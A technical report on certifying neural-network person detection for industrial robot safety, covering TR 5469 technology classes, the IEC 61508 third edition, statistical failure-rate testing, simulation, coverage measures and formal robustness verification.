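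This last step fails for the camera as specified so far. The maker can collect 50 images per combination, but nobody can calculate from this how often the network will miss a worker. The camera and its computer must together stay below 9 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, including missed workers. Unless the maker finds methods that connect the criteria to this limit, the trained parameters belong in Class III, for which TR 5469 has no solution at level A1.

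The machine builder can get a different result by changing how the network is used. A conventional laser scanner could carry out the protective stop, leaving the network only to slow the arm earlier, when it detects someone approaching. This moves the network to level C, because the scanner stops the arm even if the network misses the worker. However, the scanner would also stop the arm for every crate, as a stereo camera would. TR 5469 states that additional methods are not equally effective in every application or at every usage level. The same network could therefore be Class II in one machine and Class III in another.

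### The objection that the classes are circular

If the class changes with the application, it is not purely a property of the technology. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer criticised the classes on related grounds in 2022, when TR 5469 was still a draft. They work at the German accident insurers' research institute, which also publishes the handbook on ISO 13849. KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, published their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. Steimers and Bömer welcome much of the draft, especially its account of AI-specific risks and ways to reduce them.

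Steimers and Bömer object that the classes depend only on whether existing or future safety standards can cover a technology, not on the technology's features. Experts were writing the report because the standards did not address AI, so the class restates the problem. Sorting diseases into "curable", "curable with extra effort" and "incurable" would have the same weakness, because a doctor would need to know whether a disease is curable before classifying it. Steimers and Bömer suggest that the report's chapter on the properties of AI systems would be a better starting point. In the final version, this chapter covers the degree of automation, transparency, the complexity of the surroundings, resistance to malicious inputs, hardware and the maturity of the technology.

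The final text partly answers them. It defines the class by how far a technology satisfies a set of chosen properties, and a note calls the factors in that chapter highly relevant to the classification. But it gives no rule for deriving a class from the factors. An assessor may find that a network is opaque, works in changing surroundings and uses a new technique, and still not know whether it is Class II or Class III.

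One can defend the classes as a record of the state of the art. A technology would move from Class III to Class II once researchers found suitable methods for it, and no one could predict that from a list of features. On this reading, the class is the result of an assessment, so the assessor needs some other way to make that assessment.

KAN also objects that the usage levels ignore the risk from the machine and its application. Level A1 includes both a network that stops a slow conveyor belt, which might bruise a hand, and one that stops a press, which could crush it. The final text has not changed this. However, designers determine the required PL or SIL separately, and under TR 5469 the required level of safety is the same with or without AI. This is a reasonable answer if somebody combines the two results, but the classification table has no place for the PL or SIL.

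The report describes an AI system as a program that combines inputs with stored knowledge to produce something like a prediction. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that this description is not general enough. Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control, as on an experimental NASA F-15 that was meant to remain controllable after losing control surfaces. The controller outputs a command to the aircraft, which changes what the sensors measure next. The objection matters little for the robot's camera, which does predict whether a person is in the zone. It matters more for learned controllers. Some of these also keep learning in flight, which the table does not allow from A1 to C.

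Ladkin also points out that courts and other organisations treat even purely informative IEC documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice. A supplier could therefore face questions about its "Class II" label in a lawsuit, even though TR 5469 contains no requirements.

### Technique by technique

Annex A of TR 5469 covers the techniques of IEC 61508-3 in 19 tables. Most rows carry a comment such as "applicable to AI technology elements as well", which is easy to misread. The annex deals with Class I elements, so "applicable" often refers to the libraries and the compiled program, not the trained parameters. Many rows separate elements that are the same in every application from the models, which depend on the use case.

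The following nine techniques show the range.

| Technique | In ordinary safety software | Comment in Annex A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detecting codes | A checksum reveals corrupted data | Applicable | Transfers |
| Guaranteed maximum cycle time | The program always finishes within a fixed time | Applicable | Transfers |
| Configuration management | Developers record every version of every file | Applicable | Transfers |
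| Traceability from system to software requirements | Every system requirement leads to identifiable software requirements | Usual for general elements, sometimes difficult for models | Needs reinterpretation |
| Fault detection | The program notices wrong values or states | Includes checks for unfamiliar inputs and changed surroundings | Needs reinterpretation |
| Structural test coverage | The tests run every statement and every branch | Possible, but less informative than for ordinary code | Needs reinterpretation |
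| Limits on module size | Modules stay below a set number of lines | Count nodes, connections or layers instead | Needs reinterpretation |
| Coding standards | Programmers avoid risky constructions such as recursion | Usual for general elements, very difficult for models | Unsuitable for parameters |
| Stateless design | The output depends only on the current input | Not appropriate | Judged unsuitable |

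Some existing techniques suit neural networks particularly well. An ordinary network does the same number of multiplications for an empty floor as for a floor with three workers, so its running time hardly varies. Checksums are valuable because one flipped bit in memory can change a stored parameter from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸, but they only confirm that the parameter hasn't changed since training.

#### Traceability

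The difficulty of defining a person also affects traceability, and TR 5469 mentions pedestrians in wheelchairs as an example. To address this, the annex points to the IEC standards for protective sensors. For instance, a certain number of pixels or measurements must return a value within a stated tolerance, regardless of the software used. An engineer can trace such requirements, but they do not cover the decision that the measured object is a person.

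Other rows describe traceability from the software requirements to the architecture and detailed design as applicable without reservation. But the main text of TR 5469 states that even in a simplified network, people cannot understand what each parameter contributes to meeting a requirement. The two statements are compatible only if the annex is referring to Class I elements.

#### Fault detection and coverage

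Ordinary fault detection checks for signs of errors inside the program, such as a speed reading that jumps from 1 to 900 metres per second. A network can run without such errors and still miss a worker in a new type of reflective suit. TR 5469 therefore extends the technique to shifts in the inputs, new objects or behaviour, and changed rules, and it distinguishes faults during training from faults in use. An assessor would then need to know how often these additional checks fail.

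Structural coverage can still be measured for a trained model, but it is much less useful than in ordinary software. There, a branch that no test has run may hide a mistake, so testers aim to run every branch. A network's program has few branches and mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions. A single picture of an empty floor can run every statement, so a camera system could reach 100% statement coverage without ever being tested on a person. The tests would need to cover the range of possible inputs, and TR 5469 warns that adequate coverage of these can be difficult to achieve.

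Size limits, which exist so that a reviewer can understand a module, raise a similar problem. The annex sensibly replaces lines of code with nodes, connections or layers as the measure of size, but it gives no maximum for any of them, and nobody has established how small a person detector must be for a reviewer to understand it.

#### Stateless design

Stateless design is the only technique in the tables that the annex flatly labels "not appropriate" for AI, and it gives no reason. A program is stateless if its output depends only on the current input, which makes it easier to test. The label seems too broad, because a frozen network that processes each image separately is stateless. It is more convincing for a network that tracks a worker from one image to the next, or one that continues to learn. A committee turning the annex into requirements would do well to distinguish these cases.

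### Does IEC 61508 advise against AI?

Engineers often repeat that IEC 61508 advises against AI altogether. For example, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues write in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2020) that IEC 61508 "explicitly recommends not using artificial intelligence algorithms".

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 has an entry called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of techniques for software architecture. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1, and rates it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers may still use it at those higher levels if they justify the choice and the assessor agrees.

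The entry is about using AI to deal with faults while a system is running. It would apply to a program that detects a dead row of pixels in the robot's camera and works out what they should have shown. The network that looks for people instead carries out the safety function itself. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, finds some encouragement in the accompanying description in IEC 61508-7, which states that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels of a system.

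The camera's maker gains little from the correction, however, because the rest of IEC 61508-3 applies to all safety software, and a trained network cannot meet its expectations of a full specification and a reviewable design. According to Ladkin, older AI based on explicit logic can mostly be verified by standard methods, but the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse. KAN also found no usable information in the standard on how to deal with AI. A few other safety standards explicitly forbid AI, according to TR 5469.

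### The third edition of IEC 61508

Steimers and Bömer also reported in 2022 that the revision of IEC 61508 then under way would not deal with AI. The committee has since added a brief mention of it. The 2025 draft of the part with the definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, introduces "software technology classes" and adds "artificial intelligence" in brackets.

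BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British standards body's consultation page for the draft of Part 1, shows that the committee meant the standard to apply to Class I software and, with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. TS 22440 is a planned technical specification that builds on TR 5469. The scope excludes Class III software. The scope of the Part 3 draft, given in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, includes Class I software but mentions Classes II and III without stating whether Part 3 applies to them.

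The circularity that Steimers and Bömer criticised has more serious consequences here. If the final definitions follow TR 5469, Class I covers software that engineers can develop with existing functional safety standards, of which IEC 61508 is the most general. A supplier who wants to know whether IEC 61508 covers a component would have to determine its class, which would require knowing whether IEC 61508 can cover it.

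The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), which still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The summary of changes to Part 1 describes the new text on AI as a clarification of the scope, with references to outside guidance. The Part 3 summary (IEC, 2026) has no item on AI. It mentions guidance on "data driven systems", but the 2010 edition uses this term for programs that engineers configure with tables of data, not programs trained on data.

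TR 5469 describes the entry on AI for fault correction as under review. Neither the summary for Part 3 nor IEC's summary for Part 7, which explains the techniques, mentions a change to it, so both the entry and the misunderstanding may remain.

The draft of Part 1 also contains a note that could confuse buyers. According to BSI, a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. A camera maker could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer running a person detector, even though the detector itself has no SIL.

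## Showing a failure rate by testing

The machine builder needs to know how often the network fails to detect a worker, whatever the rating of the camera's computer. An obvious test is to have people walk into the zone and count the misses. This black-box test doesn't require anyone to understand the network's parameters.

### How many trials without a miss

Suppose the network misses a person with an unknown probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no misses in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for *p* is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

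(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a miss, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network misses at most one person in a thousand. *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) proposes this calculation for networks that no longer change after training. Jens Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe for the assessment company TÜV Rheinland. One miss in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*n*.

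The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), and the 95% upper limit on *λ* after *T* hours without one is 3/*T*. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours therefore takes three million hours without a failure, and each further level takes ten times as long.

| Limit per hour | Top of the band for | Failure-free hours needed | With 1 machine | With 100 machines |
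|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1, PL b | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2, PL d | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3, PL e | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 340 years |

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, also give 300 million hours for SIL 4. For SIL 1 they give three million hours, ten times what the formula gives for the highest failure rate in that band.

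A product whose true failure rate equals the limit has a 5% chance of getting through this test without a failure. The chance rises to 22% if the rate is half the limit, and to 74% if it is a tenth of the limit. To have a good chance of passing, the maker therefore needs a network with a failure rate several times lower than the limit.

### The numbers for the robot

If workers approach the robot ten times an hour and the network misses one approach in a thousand, there are 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 dangerous misses an hour, or one every hundred hours. PL d allows the whole function at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the network alone exceeds the limit by a factor of ten thousand. Not every miss injures someone, since the arm may be at the far end of its reach or the worker may step back in time. But the builder cannot count this again, because it was already considered in choosing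 PL d.

The budget for the camera and its computer is 9 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. At ten approaches an hour, the network may therefore miss no more than 9 × 10⁻⁸ of all approaches, or about one in 11 million, even if the hardware is perfect. Showing this takes 33 million approaches without a miss, or 3.3 million hours of testing.

The maker can save time by staging the approaches. At one every ten seconds, day and night, 33 million approaches would take ten and a half years in one test hall, or about a year in ten. This is possible, but few makers would pay for it. Also, people told to walk into a zone every ten seconds may not move like workers fetching crates.

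A cheaper option is to run the network in real factories without connecting it to the arm, while a conventional scanner protects the workers. Braband and Schäbe describe this kind of idle running in their 2022 article. A hundred cameras running this way would need 3.8 years. The scanner also trips for crates, so somebody would have to review every recording in which it tripped and the network did not react.

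### What the formula takes for granted

The miss probability must stay constant, so the maker must freeze the network and the surroundings must not change. If the maker retrains the network after a miss, the count starts again from zero. The trials must be independent and cover situations in the same proportions as in use, and the tester must notice every miss. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that software updates and changing surroundings can violate the constancy and independence assumptions in tests of self-driving cars, although the statistical models may still be useful approximations.

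*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that, strictly speaking, software has a reliability only in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. If a supplier's component has run for three million hours without failure in halls with matt grey floors, that is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in a hall with a polished floor that reflects the workers. A relay supplier has a similar problem with heat and vibration, but can measure these stresses and knows roughly how they affect wear. Nobody has a comparable scale for how difficult a factory floor is for a network.

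### Why test images are not trials

The specification for the robot's camera called for 216,000 test images. If the network got all of them right and every image counted as an independent approach, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 3/216,000, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. At ten approaches an hour, that is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ misses an hour, still about 150 times the budget.

The upper limit is higher if the images come from video. A worker who takes five seconds to cross the zone appears in 100 frames at 20 frames a second, in the same clothes and the same light. If the network detects this worker in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects the worker in all 100 frames or in none, and the frames count as one trial. The test set then contains 2,160 trials, and the upper limit rises to 1.4 misses per thousand approaches. The real number of trials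 lies between 2,160 and the number of images, and the tester cannot determine it from the number of images alone.

Correlation also means that the error rate per image does not determine how often the safety function fails. The camera has 200 milliseconds to signal "stop", which is time for four images, and one detection among them is enough. Suppose the network misses a person in 1% of images. If the misses are independent, it misses the person in all four with probability 0.01⁴, or once in 100 million approaches. If it always detects the person in all four images or in none, it misses one approach in a hundred. With the same error rate per image, the function could therefore easily meet the budget or exceed it by a factor of more than 100,000.

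*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* works through a similar case from aviation. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for no-entry signs, and the system alerts the crew if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of 12 images. The alert may fail in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. With independent misses in 10% of the images, the chance of seven or more misses is

Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

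This is well within the limit. But if glare on a sign spoils all 12 images at once, the alert fails in 10% of operations, which is 500 times the limit. The paper derives a requirement for the network from the model that treats images as independent, arguing that the requirement meets the target by construction. It rules out using the same model to verify the finished system, because images in a video are not independent. Checking only the 10% failure rate for single images therefore does not show that the alert meets its limit.

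Overall accuracy is even less informative. If people appear in 1% of the images, a network that never detects anyone is 99% accurate. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends looking at several metrics, because a single one can hide safety problems.

### Testing in the right proportions

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a simple example to show how much measured accuracy can depend on the choice of test images. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would see an accuracy of 90.7%, which neither tester's figure matches even though both worked carefully.

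The specification for the robot's camera has the same weakness. It requires 50 images for every combination of conditions, so a fifth of the minimum set shows people lying down. This is sensible for finding faults, but the miss rate on such a set does not give the miss rate in use.

A tester can correct for this by weighting. If *w*ᵢ is the share of approaches that fall into combination *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the miss probability in that combination, the overall miss probability is

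*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

The weights have to come from observing the factory, and the small groups give very loose limits on the miss rate. Fifty images of one combination without a miss, even if independent, only show that the network misses less than about 6% of such cases. If that combination makes up one approach in a thousand, it alone could cause up to 6 × 10⁻⁵ misses per approach, more than 600 times the network's allowance.

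In Wiesbrock's method, the engineer describes the operational domain as a structured list of objects and properties, and states how often each property occurs and how some depend on others. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination, and the tester uses these probabilities as weights when drawing test cases. Ideally, the engineer keeps dividing the combinations until the network is equally likely to fail on every case within one of them. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model of the frequencies is still better than none. This is convincing for a claim of 90% accuracy, but if the claim is one miss in 11 million, a rare combination that the model leaves out could account for all the misses allowed.

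### Older limits on testing software

Decades before neural networks entered safety functions, software engineers debated whether a program can have a failure rate or is only correct or incorrect. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a failure rate makes sense because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so errors do too. The same argument applies to a frozen network.

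Showing a very low failure rate takes a very large amount of testing. For a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, the average time to the first failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy would have to run for 1.14 million years, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years. Faster testing helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

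Butler and Finelli also examined models that predict reliability from the faults found so far. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending this trend to the reliability an aircraft needs, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern of diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70, because the faults that caused the most frequent failures had been removed first.

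These results do not rule out testing for the robot. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour ultra-reliable and rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ moderate. The robot's allowed failure rate is in the moderate range, so testing would take many hours but not an unreasonable number. For PL e, or for a machine whose builder cannot find a hundred similar workplaces, their conclusion that testing is infeasible applies almost unchanged.

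### Statistical evidence in the standards

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4. Part 7 states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. At SIL 4, where the recommendation is strongest, a tester would need 300 million failure-free hours.

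Other standards leave such numbers out. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, the guidelines for aviation software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a disciplined process. Ladkin calls statistical evaluation of safety software theoretically possible but controversial. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to make quantification an explicit objective. An engineer who only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

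To bring learned components into the existing framework, Braband and Schäbe (2020) treat a network's errors like random hardware failures and give them part of the same failure budget. Their example is a SIL 1 function that may fail in at most 10% of demands. They allot 5% to the hardware and 5% to the learned part, and reserve half of the learned part's share for uncertainty about its fitted parameters. The calculation is laborious even though the learned part only sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement with a known type of distribution.

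This approach means accepting known errors, because a frozen network that misses an image during validation will miss it again in use, and will probably miss similar ones too. Braband and Schäbe (2022) ask whether anyone may put into service a system known to react wrongly to certain data, and conclude that engineers will probably have to tolerate some errors and the resulting failure rate. That seems unavoidable for a network, but the argument then depends on how often a fault matters rather than whether one exists, so it is essential to know how often such data occur in use.

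They expect tests and experience in use to be enough only for low safety integrity levels such as SIL 1. For higher levels, they want an analytical argument based on a model of how the data arise, for example from the physics of a sensor. No such model exists for photographs of people. In 2020, they posed a much simpler problem to other researchers. Which checkable assumptions would let an engineer make a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard, given points on a plane that belong to two groups and a freely chosen learning method?

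Bayesian statistics can reduce the number of trials needed by including what engineers already knew. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts by assuming that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* trials with *k* failures, the estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 3,000 trials without a failure, this gives about 0.00033, but the 95% upper limit is still about one in a thousand, the same as without Bayesian statistics. Reducing the number of trials requires real prior knowledge, and a maker that has never had a similar network in service has little. Zhao and colleagues describe a cautious version that uses only partial prior knowledge and takes the most pessimistic result compatible with it. They also say that finding suitable prior knowledge for self-driving cars, and turning it into numbers, is an open problem.

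### Counting neurons instead of code

Since trials are so expensive, it would help to know when a test set has exercised the whole network. Code coverage cannot show this, because a single picture can run every statement. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the more general reason that tests based on the problem correspond to some degree to tests based on the program's structure in ordinary software, but not in most data-driven AI.

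Researchers have proposed instead counting the neurons that tests activate. A neuron is one of the small calculations in a network, and it is active when its output exceeds a set value. If 900 of 1,000 neurons are active for at least one test image, the neuron coverage is 90%. Wiesbrock's literature survey includes this measure and two more elaborate ones. One is based on how strongly a neuron reacts compared with its neighbours. The other adapts a strict form of code coverage to check how groups of neurons combine simple features into complex ones.

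A high coverage score can mislead. Suppose one neuron reacts to heads and another to legs. A single picture of a standing worker activates both, so a test set with only that picture has 100% coverage. It still lacks the case of the worker leaning into a crate, whose legs are visible but whose head is not, which activates only the second neuron. Measuring combinations of neurons would reveal the gap, but 1,000 neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

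Wiesbrock concludes, on conceptual rather than experimental grounds, that such measures can point to systematic errors but do not show that the network is good enough for its use. Zhao and colleagues similarly note, as a more general point, that even 100% coverage of a chosen criterion does not reveal the remaining risk, a problem software engineers have long known from ordinary programs. A committee could let makers use neuron coverage to look for gaps in a test set, but it has no basis for setting a percentage that corresponds to PL d, because nobody has established how coverage relates to the failure rate.

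### Simulated workers

Simulation seems to remove the main obstacle, because if a computer can generate and test one approach a second, a hundred computers can finish 33 million approaches in four days. Nobody gets hurt, the program has the exact position of each simulated person, and the tester can vary light and clothing freely. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists these advantages and calls for evidence that the tools suit the purpose, can reveal faults, work correctly and reproduce reality accurately enough. Copying or resampling existing recordings is not an adequate substitute because, as Braband and Schäbe point out, it increases only the nominal sample size.

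Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator's accuracy by estimating the failure probability once from real trials and once from simulated ones. The tester accepts the simulator if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance, with a chosen confidence. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the difference is less than two percentage points, but reaches only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. After the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios and passes. The tester then runs 50,000 simulations and estimates the probability of a near-miss at between 2.7% and 3.0%.

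This works because near-misses are common in the example. The robot's network, however, may miss only 9 × 10⁻⁸ of approaches, and a tolerance of two percentage points is more than 200,000 times as large. Even with a much smaller tolerance, 500 real approaches would almost certainly contain no miss to compare. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that a small real sample can be unrepresentative in the same way as the simulator, and that both can give the same failure rate while revealing different failures. For rare failures, they want to combine the statistics with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models, but they leave the method to future work. Confirming the simulator by comparison alone takes about as many real trials as testing the camera directly.

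### Making rare cases common

Importance sampling, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text also mentions, makes better use of each simulation. The tester generates dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then corrects for this by weighting each miss by *w*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *w*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in use and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test.

Suppose one approach in 100,000 involves a worker in dark clothing leaning into a crate in dim light, and the network misses 0.9% of these cases. They contribute 10⁻⁵ × 0.009 = 9 × 10⁻⁸ misses per approach, which uses up the whole allowance. With normal sampling, the tester would need about 11 million simulated approaches to see one such miss. If half of 100,000 simulated approaches show this situation, the tester sees about 450 misses, enough for a precise estimate. Each counts as 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵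 of a miss, so the estimate is 450 × 2 × 10⁻⁵/100,000 = 9 × 10⁻⁸, the correct value.

However, the other 50,000 simulations cover all the remaining situations. If they contain no misses, the upper limit for these situations is 3/50,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is again more than 600 times the allowance. The method can therefore measure a known danger precisely but does little to rule out unknown ones. The estimate also depends on how often the tester assumes the dangerous situation occurs. If workers lean into crates ten times as often as assumed, the true contribution is ten times the estimate.

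Testing every type of situation equally has a similar strength and weakness. Zhao and colleagues compare it with random sampling for a fault confined to one type of situation. Equal testing is better at finding the fault if that type makes up a smaller share of use than of the tests, and random sampling is better if it makes up a larger share. With 4,320 combinations, one that occurs in one approach in 100,000 gets 23 times as many tests as it would in a random sample, while common combinations get fewer. Neither method is always better, so a maker would reasonably use structured tests to find faults and a separate random sample to estimate how often the finished network fails.

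### Requirements for a test report

A committee could require the maker to define a trial as one complete approach, state how many trials the test contained and how the tester selected them, and report the number of misses with a 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate per approach. The machine builder could then multiply this limit by the number of approaches per hour at the workplace. A camera that missed nobody in 30,000 approaches would have a limit of one miss in 10,000 approaches, or one every thousand hours at ten approaches an hour. This limit is far too high for PL d, but a buyer could compare it with another camera's and decide how much of the risk other devices must cover.

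Requiring makers to demonstrate PL d by testing alone would exclude nearly all of those without access to many similar workplaces. Counting simulated trials as evidence would require a way to show that the simulator is accurate for failures too rare to appear in the real sample. Accepting fewer real trials would require a justified model for predicting how a network behaves in situations that fall between those already tested.

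## Robustness, confidence scores and explanations

A tester can only try images that somebody has recorded or simulated, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every image that differs from a recorded one by less than a set amount. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. If each value may go up or down by at most two steps, the image has up to 5³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 2,148 digits. For some networks, a program called a verifier can prove that the network gives the same result for all these versions.

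Robustness means that a network keeps performing well when its inputs change. Standards documents on AI also deal with a network's confidence in its output and with explanations of its decisions. Researchers have developed measures for all three that a standard can name. The standard also needs a limit for each, such as a maximum permitted error, but nobody has derived a general limit from a tolerable risk.

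### Proving a property of a small network

Let *x*⁰ be a recorded image that shows a person, *x*ⱼ the brightness of pixel *j* on a scale from 0 to 1, and *f*(*x*) the network's score. The camera stops the arm if the score exceeds a threshold *t*. The network is locally robust at *x*⁰ with radius *ε* if

*f*(*x*) > *t* for every image *x* with |*x*ⱼ − *x*⁰ⱼ| ≤ *ε* for all pixels *j*

An image within the radius that breaks this rule is a counterexample. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a network fail.

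Local robustness concerns one recorded image at a time. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, the series on the robustness of neural networks, states that a guarantee for one image does not extend to other images in the dataset (ISO/IEC, 2023). A global property holds for all possible inputs. Engineers can write global properties for an aircraft's collision avoidance system because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. This is harder for a camera because a single pixel has no meaning by itself.

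The following network has two pixels and two neurons, and its threshold is 0:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*f* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.1

The function max(0, *z*), known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most current networks use it or something similar. For a recorded image with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, the score is 0.2 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the arm stops. A verifier can check in three steps whether it still stops if each pixel changes by up to 0.1:

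1. It calculates a range for each neuron separately. With *x*₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.4 and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.2. The score could then be as low as 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. This settles nothing, because no image gives the lowest *h*₁ and the highest *h*₂ at the same time.
2. It keeps track of how the neurons depend on the pixels. In this range *h*₁ always equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, and *h*₂ never lies above the straight line (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.8)/2. The score is therefore at least 0.5*x*₁ − 1.5*x*₂ + 0.5, which is never below 0. The proof just fails, since the score has to be above 0.
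3. It splits the problem at the bend in *h*₂. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 1, the score is *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. If the sum is more than 1, the score is 1.1 − 2*x*₂, which is also at least 0.1. The arm stops in both cases, which completes the proof.

The property is false at a radius of 0.2. The image with both pixels at 0.6 scores 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so changing only the second pixel keeps the arm moving. The property holds for every radius below 0.15.

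### Worst-case run times

Each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so thirty such neurons can produce 2³⁰, or about a billion. A good verifier rules out most of these without examining each one.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that a general form of the problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly when one exists. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), the problem remains NP-complete even if no layer has more than four neurons.

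Some papers make a stronger claim that has lost its support. A simple method lists all the regions in which the network behaves like a single linear formula. For *d* inputs, ℓ layers and *n* neurons per hidden layer, this takes about *n*^((ℓ−1)*d*) steps, multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly. With five inputs, three layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer, that is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time in the number of variables.

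Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The conclusion that listing regions is essentially optimal therefore no longer follows, although nobody has shown it is wrong. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

This has not made verifiers any faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined a similar algorithm that OpenAI announced in the same month. That algorithm is no better than exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A committee can still say that exact verification may take impractically long, but it should not cite the hypothesis as the reason.

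### Results from the 2026 competition

Worst cases do not show how verifiers perform on typical networks. Every year, researchers compare their verifiers on a common set of tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, on networks that varied greatly in size.

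| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight states |
| Vision transformers for small photos | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | One brightness step out of 255 |
| Recognising objects in a room | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny movements of the camera |
| A large image classifier, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all pixels |

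The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. It runs the second and third steps of the small example on graphics processors, with many refinements.

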